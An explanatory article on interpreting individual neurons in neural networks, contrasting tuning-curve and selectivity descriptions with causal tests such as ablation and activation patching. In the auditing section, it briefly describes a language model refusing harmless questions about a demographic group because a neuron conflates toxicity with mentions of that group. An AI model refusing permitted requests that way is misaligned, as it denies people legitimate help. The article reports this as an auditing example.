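# Neuron descriptions in neural networks: activation correlations compared with causal tests

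## What does a neuron's tuning tell us, and what does it leave out?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The weights come from training, so nobody assigns the neurons their roles. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works therefore often begin by recording which inputs make a neuron active and noting what those inputs have in common. A typical result is "This neuron detects dogs." This description is correlational because it rests only on how the activation varies from input to input. It may not hold when researchers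 intervene by altering the input or the neuron.

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "neuron" for one coordinate of that list. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, need a slightly broader definition because they apply each filter at every position in a picture. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, count the entire map as one unit and average over the grid when they need a single activation.

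### Tuning curves and selectivity

The practice of describing a neuron by its preferred inputs comes from the study of the senses in animals. The standard tool is the tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) compares a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station. Its classic example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of the cat. In 1958, according to *The life of the cortical column*, they had spent hours on a single cell before it went off "like a machine gun" when they slid a black dot into the instrument. They later showed that the firing of many cells in this region depends on the position and orientation of an edge, with a bell-shaped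 curve around a preferred angle.

Neuroscientists relied on tuning for a practical reason. Recording from one cell is routine, but as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, silencing one cell in a living brain and measuring the consequences is technically very hard. Researchers then carried the habit over to artificial networks, where this reason is much weaker because they can read every activation and weight and silence any unit.

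The tuning curve is a conditional average, f(θ) = E[r | θ], where θ is the stimulus property and r is the response, which for an artificial neuron is its activation. When the property is a category such as "dog" or "truck", the curve is one average per class. Averaging hides how the response varies with other properties of the stimulus, and the average depends on which inputs the researcher collected.

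A neuron's activity is not always most informative about the stimulus at the peak of its tuning curve, though the neuron is usually taken to represent that stimulus. Butts and Goldman compared this usual reading with the view that the steep flanks of the curve matter most, because a small change in the stimulus changes the response most there, while the slope at the peak is zero. They computed how much information a model neuron's responses carry about each stimulus. With little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, but with four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak.

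For classes, a single number often replaces the whole curve. Morcos and colleagues adapted the class selectivity index from similar indices in neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The range from 0 to 1 depends on activations never being negative, as was true in the hidden layers that Morcos and colleagues examined.

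The index measures preference for one class, and Morcos and colleagues caution that it does not fully measure information. With ten equally common classes, a unit might output 3 for every image from five of them and 0 for every image from the other five. Setting aside one of the top classes, the mean over the other nine is 12/9, or about 1.33, so the index is only about 0.38. Yet the unit's output gives one full bit of information about the class, because it splits the classes in half. A unit that fires for a single class scores a perfect 1 but gives less than half a bit. Adding 10 to every activation in the dog example also lowers the index from 0.5 to 2/24, or about 0.08, even though the unit is no less informative, since the next layer could subtract the constant. Although a high score is good evidence of a preference for one class in the recordings, a low score is poor evidence that the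 unit is uninformative.

### Two causal links

The input affects a neuron's activation, which may in turn affect the output. Mueller and colleagues call anything that sits between a cause and its effect in this way a mediator. The description "dog neuron" combines two claims. The input-side claim is about what activates the neuron, such as the presence of a dog rather than something that tends to accompany dogs. The output-side claim is about how the neuron's activity affects the network's output, for instance by pushing it towards the answer "dog". Either claim can be true while the other is false, and recorded correlations alone establish neither.

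An ordinary trained network gives the same activation whenever it receives the same picture, so the picture as a whole certainly caused the activation. But features of pictures often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one was responsible. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when a photograph contains grass and 0 otherwise, and grass appears in 90 per cent of a collection's dog photographs and 10 per cent of the rest. The unit's average activation is 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for other classes, and its selectivity index is 0.8. By the usual standards it is strongly dog-selective, even though it responds only to grass. A photograph of a dog on a pavement would reveal this, but only if the test included one.

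The textbook case from neuroscience has the same ambiguity. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that a cell classed as an edge detector could equally represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, or a small piece of visual texture. By the standard of correlation, it plausibly represents all three at once. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a version of the problem for language models, in which a classifier trained to detect truth from a model's activations may have learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training examples. More recordings of the same kind do not help. The researcher has to vary the candidate property while holding the correlated properties fixed, or find inputs where one occurs without the others.

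A tuning curve relates a neuron's activation to the stimulus, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the network's output. Correlating the activation with the output doesn't establish that effect either, because an input that drives both will make them rise and fall together even if the neuron has no influence on the output. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner take their standard for causation from the philosophy of science, where X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed.

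### Two units with the same tuning

A network small enough to check by hand shows how completely the two links can separate. It has two hidden units, A and B. Each outputs 1 when the picture contains a dog and 0 when it does not. The network's output is a score for "dog":

output = 2 × A + 0 × B

The score is 2 for a dog and 0 for anything else. We then show the network a dog and silence one unit at a time by holding its activation at zero.

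| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation for dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation for other classes | 0 | 0 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a dog, nothing silenced | 2 | 2 |
| Output for a dog, this unit silenced | 0 | 2 |

Units A and B have identical tuning curves and the highest possible selectivity, and no quantity computed from their activations could distinguish them. But silencing A takes the score from 2 to 0, while silencing B has no effect. Unit B's activation correlates perfectly with the output because the picture causes both to be high for dogs and low for everything else.

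Mueller and colleagues give the general measure behind the last two rows of the table, the indirect effect. Let m be some number read from the output, and z the neuron. Run the network on an input x, so that z takes its natural value z₁, then run it again on the same input with z forced to another value z₂, and subtract:

indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The word "do" means that the researcher set the value, rather than the network computing it. In the toy network, with z₂ = 0, the indirect effect on a dog picture is 2 − 0 = 2 for unit A and 2 − 2 = 0 for unit B.

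A unit can also affect the network's answers without being tuned, so a researcher who discards untuned units as unimportant may discard one that the network's accuracy depends on. For example, we can add a unit C that outputs 1 for every picture, give it a weight of −1, and have the network answer "dog" whenever the score is zero or higher. Dogs now score 1 and everything else scores −1, so the answers are right. Unit C has a flat tuning curve, an index of 0 and no information about the class. But silencing it raises the scores to 2 for dogs and 0 for everything else, so the network calls every picture a dog.

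Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, as the toy case does, and a unit's influence typically passes through many later units that can amplify, cancel or duplicate it. The toy case shows only that tuning data, however much is collected, cannot rule out that a unit's influence differs from what its tuning suggests. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained networks.

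### Encoded, used and faithful

Researchers distinguish between the information a neuron encodes and the information the network uses. A neuron encodes information if someone can recover it from the neuron's activation. The network uses that information if its output depends on the information in that neuron. Units A and B both encode the presence of a dog, but the network uses only A. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, apply a stricter test of use to groups of neurons. Modifying the neurons should change the model's prediction about the attribute in question and no other attribute. The last requirement matters because unit C has a large effect on the toy network's answers but contains no information about dogs, so it would be odd to say that the network uses C's information about dogs.

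A network can hold information that it does not use, such as leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never touches (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the mainstream philosophical theories they draw on, a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature.

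Baker and colleagues draw finer distinctions between "encoded" and "used" information. Information may be present but irrelevant to the system's goals, like the texture of the walls to a rat looking for food in a maze. It may be relevant but in an awkward format. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before that identity is easy to read off. Or it may be relevant and conveniently formatted but play no part in what the system does. Unit B belongs in this last group, which is the most likely to mislead because relevance and easy readability make a neuron look important.

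A unit can also affect a network's output without encoding the feature in question, as with unit C. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches, encoding without use and use without encoding, in vision models that count objects. Recordings therefore remain useful alongside an intervention, which can show that a unit matters without showing what it contributes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this gap as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

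Researchers call a description faithful when it matches what the neuron does in the network's computation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) want explanations to be faithful to how a model "actually reasons and behaves". They first check whether the neuron activates on all the inputs that the explanation picks out and on no others. They then intervene on the neuron and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A description can pass the first check perfectly and still fail the second, as "Unit B detects dogs" does.

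So "faithful" has no definite meaning until the test is specified, including both the inputs and the kind of intervention. For example, silencing unit A when the input is a cat leaves the output at 0, because A was already at 0. Someone who tested only cats would conclude that neither A nor B affects the output. Hu and colleagues treat this dependence on measurement as the principle that qualifies all their others.

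### Editing, steering and auditing

Knowing what information a neuron encodes may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a network has picked up from its training data. Kriegeskorte and Wei warn against treating the tuning curve as a mechanism but still regard it as a useful first description. It is also an easy way to find units worth testing experimentally. The difference between what a neuron encodes and what it causes matters once people act on the descriptions. Huang and colleagues list safety assessments, bias detection and model editing among the hoped-for applications, and each of these needs a claim about how the neuron affects the network's output.

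An engineer who wants the toy network to stop recognising dogs might choose which unit to edit by its tuning. Editing unit A works, but editing unit B leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Steering, which means forcing a unit high or low to push the output in a chosen direction, also fails on unit B. Even when a unit does affect the output, a description based on the inputs that excite it most doesn't show what else depends on it, so an edit aimed at one behaviour may damage others.

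Auditors can make both kinds of error. Suppose a neuron in a bank's model tracks the applicant's sex. This does not show that sex affects the lending decision, since the neuron may resemble unit B. If silencing the neuron changes nothing, sex may still affect the decision, because the same information may reach it through other units whose tuning looked less striking. Mueller and colleagues give an example that concerns what a neuron responds to. A language model refuses a user's request, and the auditor wants to know whether the model detected toxicity or only the mention of a particular demographic group, which often accompanies toxic text. A neuron that responds to either could be labeled "toxic content" on ordinary data, and a model that relied on it would refuse harmless questions about that group.

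*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) contrasts a weak hypothesis about feature selectivity with a stronger one. "If feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons" is weak because it predicts only that such neurons exist. The stronger version predicts that silencing neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, will lower accuracy on images containing that feature, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The paper also gives an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and specifies the result that would favour it. Tuning curves are the source of the selectivity hypothesis, but testing it requires an intervention.

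## How are neuron descriptions made, and are they right about what activates the neuron?

To produce a description such as "dog neuron", researchers usually run the network on a large collection of inputs and rank the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron. They then write down what the top few have in common. Finding these top-activating examples requires no labels and works for text as well as pictures, which is why many later methods build on it. But naming the common element takes judgement. Photographs of terriers on lawns, for example, would support "terrier", "dog", "fur" or "grass".

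### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues automated the naming with a method called Network Dissection, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, describe as perhaps the first to generate text descriptions of vision neurons automatically. It relies on Broden, a set of pictures with concept labels for individual pixels. For each picture x, the researchers take a unit's feature map, stretch it to the size of the picture and keep only the area where the activation exceeds a threshold. Call this area M(x), and let L(x) be the area that carries the label for some concept, such as "dog". The match between the unit and the concept is their intersection over union:

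IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels, and both sums run over all the pictures. Suppose the unit's active area covers 400 pixels, dogs cover 500, and the two share 300. The union is 400 + 500 − 300 = 600, and the IoU is 0.5. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU. A broader concept can score lower even if it covers more of the active area. If animals cover 2,000 pixels and share 350 with the active area, the IoU for "animal" is 350 / 2,050, or about 0.17.

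The threshold discards information about how the unit behaves at lower activations, and the unit can only receive a name already in the label set. Oikarinen and colleagues found that methods using Broden did relatively poorly on the late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They think this is likely because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species. Later researchers replaced the fixed labels with models that match pictures to words, or with language models that write free-form descriptions of the top-activating images.

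### Explaining and simulating language-model neurons

For neurons in language models, the best-known procedure is that of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to describe every neuron in the much older GPT-2. First GPT-4 receives passages of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, together with the neuron's activation on each token. From these it writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on, a step that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise in *Automated Interpretability*. In the next step, a language model receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation on every token. The researchers call this simulation. Finally they compute the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, which is the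 simulation score:

ρ = mean[(a − μ_a)(s − μ_s)] / (σ_a σ_s)

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

OpenAI reports that the pipeline covered 307,200 neurons and that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation raised the scores. OpenAI cautions that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they are "simply describing a correlation", and that they don't cover the neuron's effects later in the network. Huang and colleagues later audited the explanations and found errors even among the most confident ones.

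An explanation can score well even when it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for studying language models, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation scoring tends to favour such explanations. If most of the test passages come from places where the feature is active, few of them contain "stop" in any other setting, so few of the explanation's mistakes affect the score. Bills and colleagues had met the same problem. They credit Leo Gao, a member of the team, with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

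Simulation is now one of several ways to score a description. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists three others: asking a language model whether a text fits the description, generating new inputs from the description and recording the neuron's response, and measuring the neuron's influence on the output.

### What the top of the list hides

Suppose a collection of pictures includes 2,000 of animals, 100 of which show terriers, and a neuron activates only on the terriers. The description "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall, the share of activating inputs that match the description, is 100 per cent. But its precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the neuron, is only 5 per cent. Checking the description against the top-activating pictures cannot reveal this low precision, because they all show animals.

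A description can also be too narrow and still fit the pictures that activate the neuron most. If a neuron responds strongly to terriers and moderately to all other dogs, its top pictures suggest "terrier", which leaves out most of the inputs that activate it. A researcher who sees only those pictures has to guess how the neuron responds to other inputs.

Many published evaluations share this weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two sanity checks for metrics that score descriptions. The score should fall when some of a concept's correct labels are deleted, and also when wrong ones are added. Metrics that consider only highly activating inputs fail at least one check, as do evaluations that mix top inputs with random ones. The AUC, which is the probability that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it, also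 fails at least one. The correlation between activation and concept over the whole collection passes both.

Measuring that correlation with human raters is expensive, because someone must decide for every picture whether the concept is there. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that evaluating one description of one neuron would cost around $600. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. The researchers instead chose mostly pictures on which the neuron was strongly active and the image-text model SigLIP detected the concept, then reweighted the ratings to correct for this selection. This cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

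Rater error was the other obstacle. In a trial on clear concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 pictures, raters would correctly mark 87 of those 100 and wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present, so that one stray "yes" had little effect.

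They then compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which matches activations to words through an image-text model, had 0.16, and the other three had about 0.12. Two of those three used large language models to write detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two did no better because they focus on the highest activations and produce overly specific text, and because their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations fits its description to the full range of activations. In 2026 the team published a larger version of the study, with three raters and 180 pictures per description. The averages fell to between 0.09 and 0.15. Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was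 no longer statistically significant when the analysis used human ratings without SigLIP's estimates.

These correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activation. Rating errors lower the measured correlation, so the descriptions are probably somewhat better than that figure suggests. The correlations are also low partly because each neuron is usually described with only one concept. In an automated version of the test on the ResNet-50 classifier, the correlation for one variant of Linear Explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could use several concepts per neuron, a little over four on average.

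### A different dataset, a different concept

The top-ranked inputs also depend on the collection. For example, the grass unit that looked dog-selective would look football-selective in a set of sports photographs.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed when the researchers tested the same model on sentences from a different dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over four datasets. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes these patterns as entirely unrelated. The effect also appeared for other directions in activation space,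 which are weighted combinations of neurons.

The survey suggests that the sentences that activate a neuron most may share a theme partly because they come from the same dataset. BERT's activations formed clusters by dataset, and a simple classifier could tell from them which dataset a sentence came from. The top sentences in one cluster therefore may have nothing in common with those in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing hypotheses on several datasets, but this cannot separate two features that occur together in all of them.

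### Can people predict the effect of an edit?

To separate such features, the researcher has to change the input. They record the neuron's activation on a picture, alter one thing in the picture, record the activation again, and subtract one activation from the other. The researcher does not alter the neuron, so the result tests only the claim about what activates it.

Some researchers hoped that synthetic images called feature visualisations would provide causal information without the need to edit photographs. To make one, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation. The resulting image should contain what drives the unit and little else, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of the face.

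In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that anyone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict how editing an image will change that activation. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought activated it more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

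| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Two of the researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Top-activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key area | 66% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives the crowd workers' accuracy with synthetic images as 68 per cent. The images raised accuracy by only seven or eight points over no references, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. Two simple rules that require no knowledge of the unit came close, each scoring 63 per cent. One was to choose the copy in which the main object was less hidden, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the plainer region.

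Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low accuracy, since two of the researchers did only slightly better than the crowd workers. A stronger concern, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that a square of fixed size may not match the part of the picture that matters. Accuracy also varied widely between units. Participants did well on one that apparently responded to yellow and black, and accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. People did therefore learn from the pictures what activates some units, but for most units their accuracy was close to chance or just above it, even though every photograph in the test activated the unit strongly.

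### Removing the named object

The occlusion experiment measured what people learn from pictures but did not test a written description. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) test written descriptions by editing pictures according to them.

One method for writing descriptions involves a kind of experiment. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the researchers record the neuron's mean activation on them. The language model then sees the scores so far and proposes a new concept, for ten rounds. For one neuron, the best concepts on the starting list of ImageNet class names were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round the model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. Generating new pictures means the test isn't limited to a fixed collection, but features can still be correlated, because a generated picture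 of weightlifting will probably also contain a gym.

For the removal test, Zaigrajew and colleagues asked an image-editing model to remove the named concept from a photograph, then measured the neuron's activation again. Removing a volcano brought the activation of a "volcano" neuron close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for a "steam train" neuron. Altering or removing a barometer caused a smaller drop in the activation of a "barometer" neuron. In these pictures, the activation therefore depended on something that disappeared with the object.

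The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed unrelated parts of the scene, so a person had to inspect the results. The edited picture could also differ in resolution from the original, which Zaigrajew and colleagues found could lower activations artificially. For one neuron, activation rose after the edit in one picture out of six. A failed test might therefore result from a wrong label or a bad edit, and the editing itself might cause part of a drop in activation. Removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph would show how large that part is. The neurons were chosen at random from those already strongly associated with their labels, so the examples do not show how often descriptions in general would pass.

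Removing the concept from an image also doesn't test how precisely the label describes the neuron. A neuron whose activation depends on the volcano in one photograph may not respond to most other volcanoes, or may respond equally to any dark cone against the sky. LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 when activations on generated pictures of the concept were compared with activations on control images. Across whole collections of real photographs, the neurons' activations had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with SigLIP's estimates of how well each photograph fitted the label. SigLIP's errors may explain part of the gap, but Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the two scores were only weakly related from neuron to neuron, so a high score on the first test is poor evidence of a high score on the second.

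### Neurons that respond to what is missing

All of these methods look for something whose presence activates the neuron. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study neurons that encode the absence of a concept. They define these as neurons whose activation drops when the concept is added to an input.

Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the unwanted concept, along with some source of positive input. For example, a neuron that helps to identify Irish setters might compute

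z = S − P, activation = max(0, z)

where S is 1 if the picture shows setter features and P is 1 if it shows the snout of a spaniel. A picture with setter features alone gives an activation of 1, and adding a spaniel's snout brings it down to 0. The top-activating pictures would all show setters without spaniel snouts. They would also lack cars, teapots and almost everything else, so nobody could tell from the list that the missing snout was the absence that mattered. The bottom of the list is no more helpful, because a spaniel and a car both give an activation of 0. The difference appears only in z, before the function that turns negative numbers into zero: the spaniel gives −1 and the car gives 0. Hesse and colleagues therefore look for the inputs that make z as low as possible.

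To find out whether real classifiers contain such neurons, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last main layer of three networks. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
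| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patch is a control for the damage that any pasted square does. It lowered the average activation by about a tenth in VGG19 and ResNet-50, while the least activating patch lowered it by 68 and 83 per cent respectively. The effect was in the same direction but smaller in ViT-B/16, which has a different architecture. Some drop was to be expected, because Hesse and colleagues picked the least activating patches for their low activations. But the experiment also showed that these patches still suppressed the neuron when pasted into the corner of a picture that otherwise excited it strongly. The experiment does not identify the concept in the patch, so they relied on inspection for that. In the cases they illustrate, neurons important for one dog breed were often suppressed by features of a similar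 breed.

The same experiment causally tested an older kind of description. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had extended Network Dissection to logical combinations of concepts, including ones with "NOT". Their method assigns a "NOT" when a unit's active area and the concept's labelled area do not overlap. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the excluded concepts, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same neurons. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. So although the units were inactive where those concepts appeared, the concepts did not suppress them.

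A correction can leave part of a fault in place if it overlooks how the model uses a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case contained a coloured patch and no malignant case did. A standard correction penalises the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The corrected model recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions in pictures without a patch, but only 17 per cent when the researchers added one, because the patch still suppressed the output for "malignant". Penalising that effect too raised the 17 per cent to 43 per cent.

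## How is a causal test of a neuron run?

Editing a picture tests what activates a neuron. To test what the neuron does to the output, a researcher keeps the input fixed and changes the neuron's activation while the network runs. The result is informative only if the researcher predicted it beforehand, used a task the network can already do, and made the same change to other neurons for comparison.

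### From a description to a prediction

Most neuron descriptions, such as "this neuron represents years", don't include a prediction of how the output should change when someone alters the neuron. Huang and colleagues therefore build a task whose correct answer depends on the concept. To test a neuron described as representing years, they give a language model the prompt "The year after Y is", where the correct continuation is Y + 1. If the neuron represents the year, changing its activation should change the answer, and the researcher can work out the new answer in advance.

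The test requires tasks that the model solves perfectly, because otherwise a wrong answer after the intervention could be one of the model's ordinary mistakes. It also uses two tasks for each concept, because neurons with the same vague description can do different jobs. A neuron described as "numerical values" might detect a number if it is in the first layer, or help compare two numbers if it is in a middle layer. One of the number tasks therefore has the model convert miles to kilometres, and the other has it judge whether one year came before or after another. Success on a single task is strong evidence for a description. A single failure is weaker evidence against it, since a better-chosen task might have succeeded, but each further failure makes the description less credible.

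Accuracy is the simplest measure of an intervention's effect, but it misses interventions that make the right answer less likely but leave it as the model's top choice. Researchers can instead use the logits, the raw scores a language model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the measure, or the way of producing replacement activations, can change the conclusions about a model. Trying several measures and reporting only the most striking one is therefore not a fair test.

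### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with a value that contains no information about the current input. Let a(x) be the activation on input x, and let M(x; a ← c) be the network's output on x when the researcher holds the activation at c. The common methods differ only in c:

| Method | Replacement value c |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[a(X′)], the neuron's average over a set of inputs |
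| Resample ablation | a(X′), its activation on another input X′ drawn at random |

Subtracting the performance of M(x; a ← c) from that of M(x) gives the indirect effect, which the researcher averages over the inputs.

The toy network from earlier shows how much the choice can matter. Units A and B both detect dogs, but the score depends only on A and on unit C, which lowers every score by 1. In this example, one picture in ten shows a dog, and the intact network classifies every picture correctly. Its accuracy after each ablation is as follows.

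| Unit ablated | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Mean and resample ablation of C change nothing because C always outputs 1. A researcher who used only one ablation method would learn either that the network depends on C or that C carries no information about the picture, but not both.

Overall accuracy understates how much ablating A impairs dog recognition. After zero or mean ablation, the network misses every dog but gets everything else right, so accuracy on dog pictures alone would fall from 100 per cent to 0. Resampling lowers overall accuracy further because a picture without a dog sometimes receives the activation from a picture with one, and the network then wrongly detects a dog.

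Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use mean ablation on convolutional networks because it blocks the information passing through a filter but keeps the average signal that later layers receive. But the mean may be a value that the neuron never outputs, such as 0.1 for unit A.

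Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradual adjustment. They tested parts of GPT-2 small larger than single neurons, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median part, optimal ablation had 11 per cent of the effect of zero ablation, 33 per cent of the effect of mean ablation and 18 per cent of the effect of resample ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so most of the damage measured with the usual three came from the replacement value. This distortion makes the raw size of an effect hard to interpret.

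### Control sets and held-out inputs

Removing almost any large group of neurons harms a network somewhat, so a fall in accuracy says little until the researcher has removed a comparable group. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their measure. They identify a set of parts that seem to matter for a task, then draw a random control set from the rest of the model, with the same number of parts and the same mix of types. Their formula is

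necessity = (accuracy with the control set ablated − accuracy with the chosen set ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose the intact model is right 80 per cent of the time, ablating the control set lowers this to 70 per cent, and ablating the chosen set lowers it to 30 per cent. The necessity of the chosen set is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Without the control set, the researcher would have attributed the whole 50-point drop to the chosen neurons. For single neurons, a stricter control would also come from the same layer, since ablation may do more damage in some layers than in others.

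Li and Subramani choose the parts using 1,000 examples and measure accuracy on 200 others, so that a set isn't judged important just because it happens to suit the first examples. This is a real risk with single neurons. For every example in six tasks, they estimated each neuron's causal effect and listed the top 10 per cent. They then kept the neurons that appeared on at least half of a task's lists. In the median case, these recurring neurons made up only about 4 per cent of an example's list. Most of the neurons that seemed important for one addition problem, for example, were not consistently important for others. Ablating this small set still did clearly more harm than ablating its control in most tasks, though not in a task on Boolean logic.

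A random control can't show that neurons matter for one task specifically, since a set might be necessary for everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested for this by also ablating the sets they found for other tasks. If task A loses 40 points when its own set is ablated and an average of 35 when the other tasks' sets are, the specificity gap is 5 points. When they chose among large parts of the model, the average gap was only 0.7 points with one method of ranking the parts and 5.4 with another. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. These conclusions held when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

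### Interchange interventions

Ablation removes everything a neuron carries, so it can't show which piece of information mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The activations encode that the text is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a neuron that carries any of this information could make the answer wrong. To isolate the landmark, they suggest running the model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and inserting it when the model runs on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Using an activation saved from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would test for the language instead.

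This procedure is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Huang and colleagues use it to test written descriptions. The input whose output they want to change is the base, b, and the input that supplies the activation is the source, s. If the description is right, then

τ(M(b; a ← a(s))) = τ(M(s))

where τ turns the network's output into the behaviour of interest, such as the year it gives. The equation states that the base run, with one activation taken from the source run, should produce the source's answer.

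In one example, the base prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024, and the source prompt is "The year after 2000 is". The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the model on the base prompt, replacing that neuron's activation with the recorded one. The other neurons still receive the prompt about 2023. If the neuron encodes the year and the model uses it to produce the answer, the output should be 2001.

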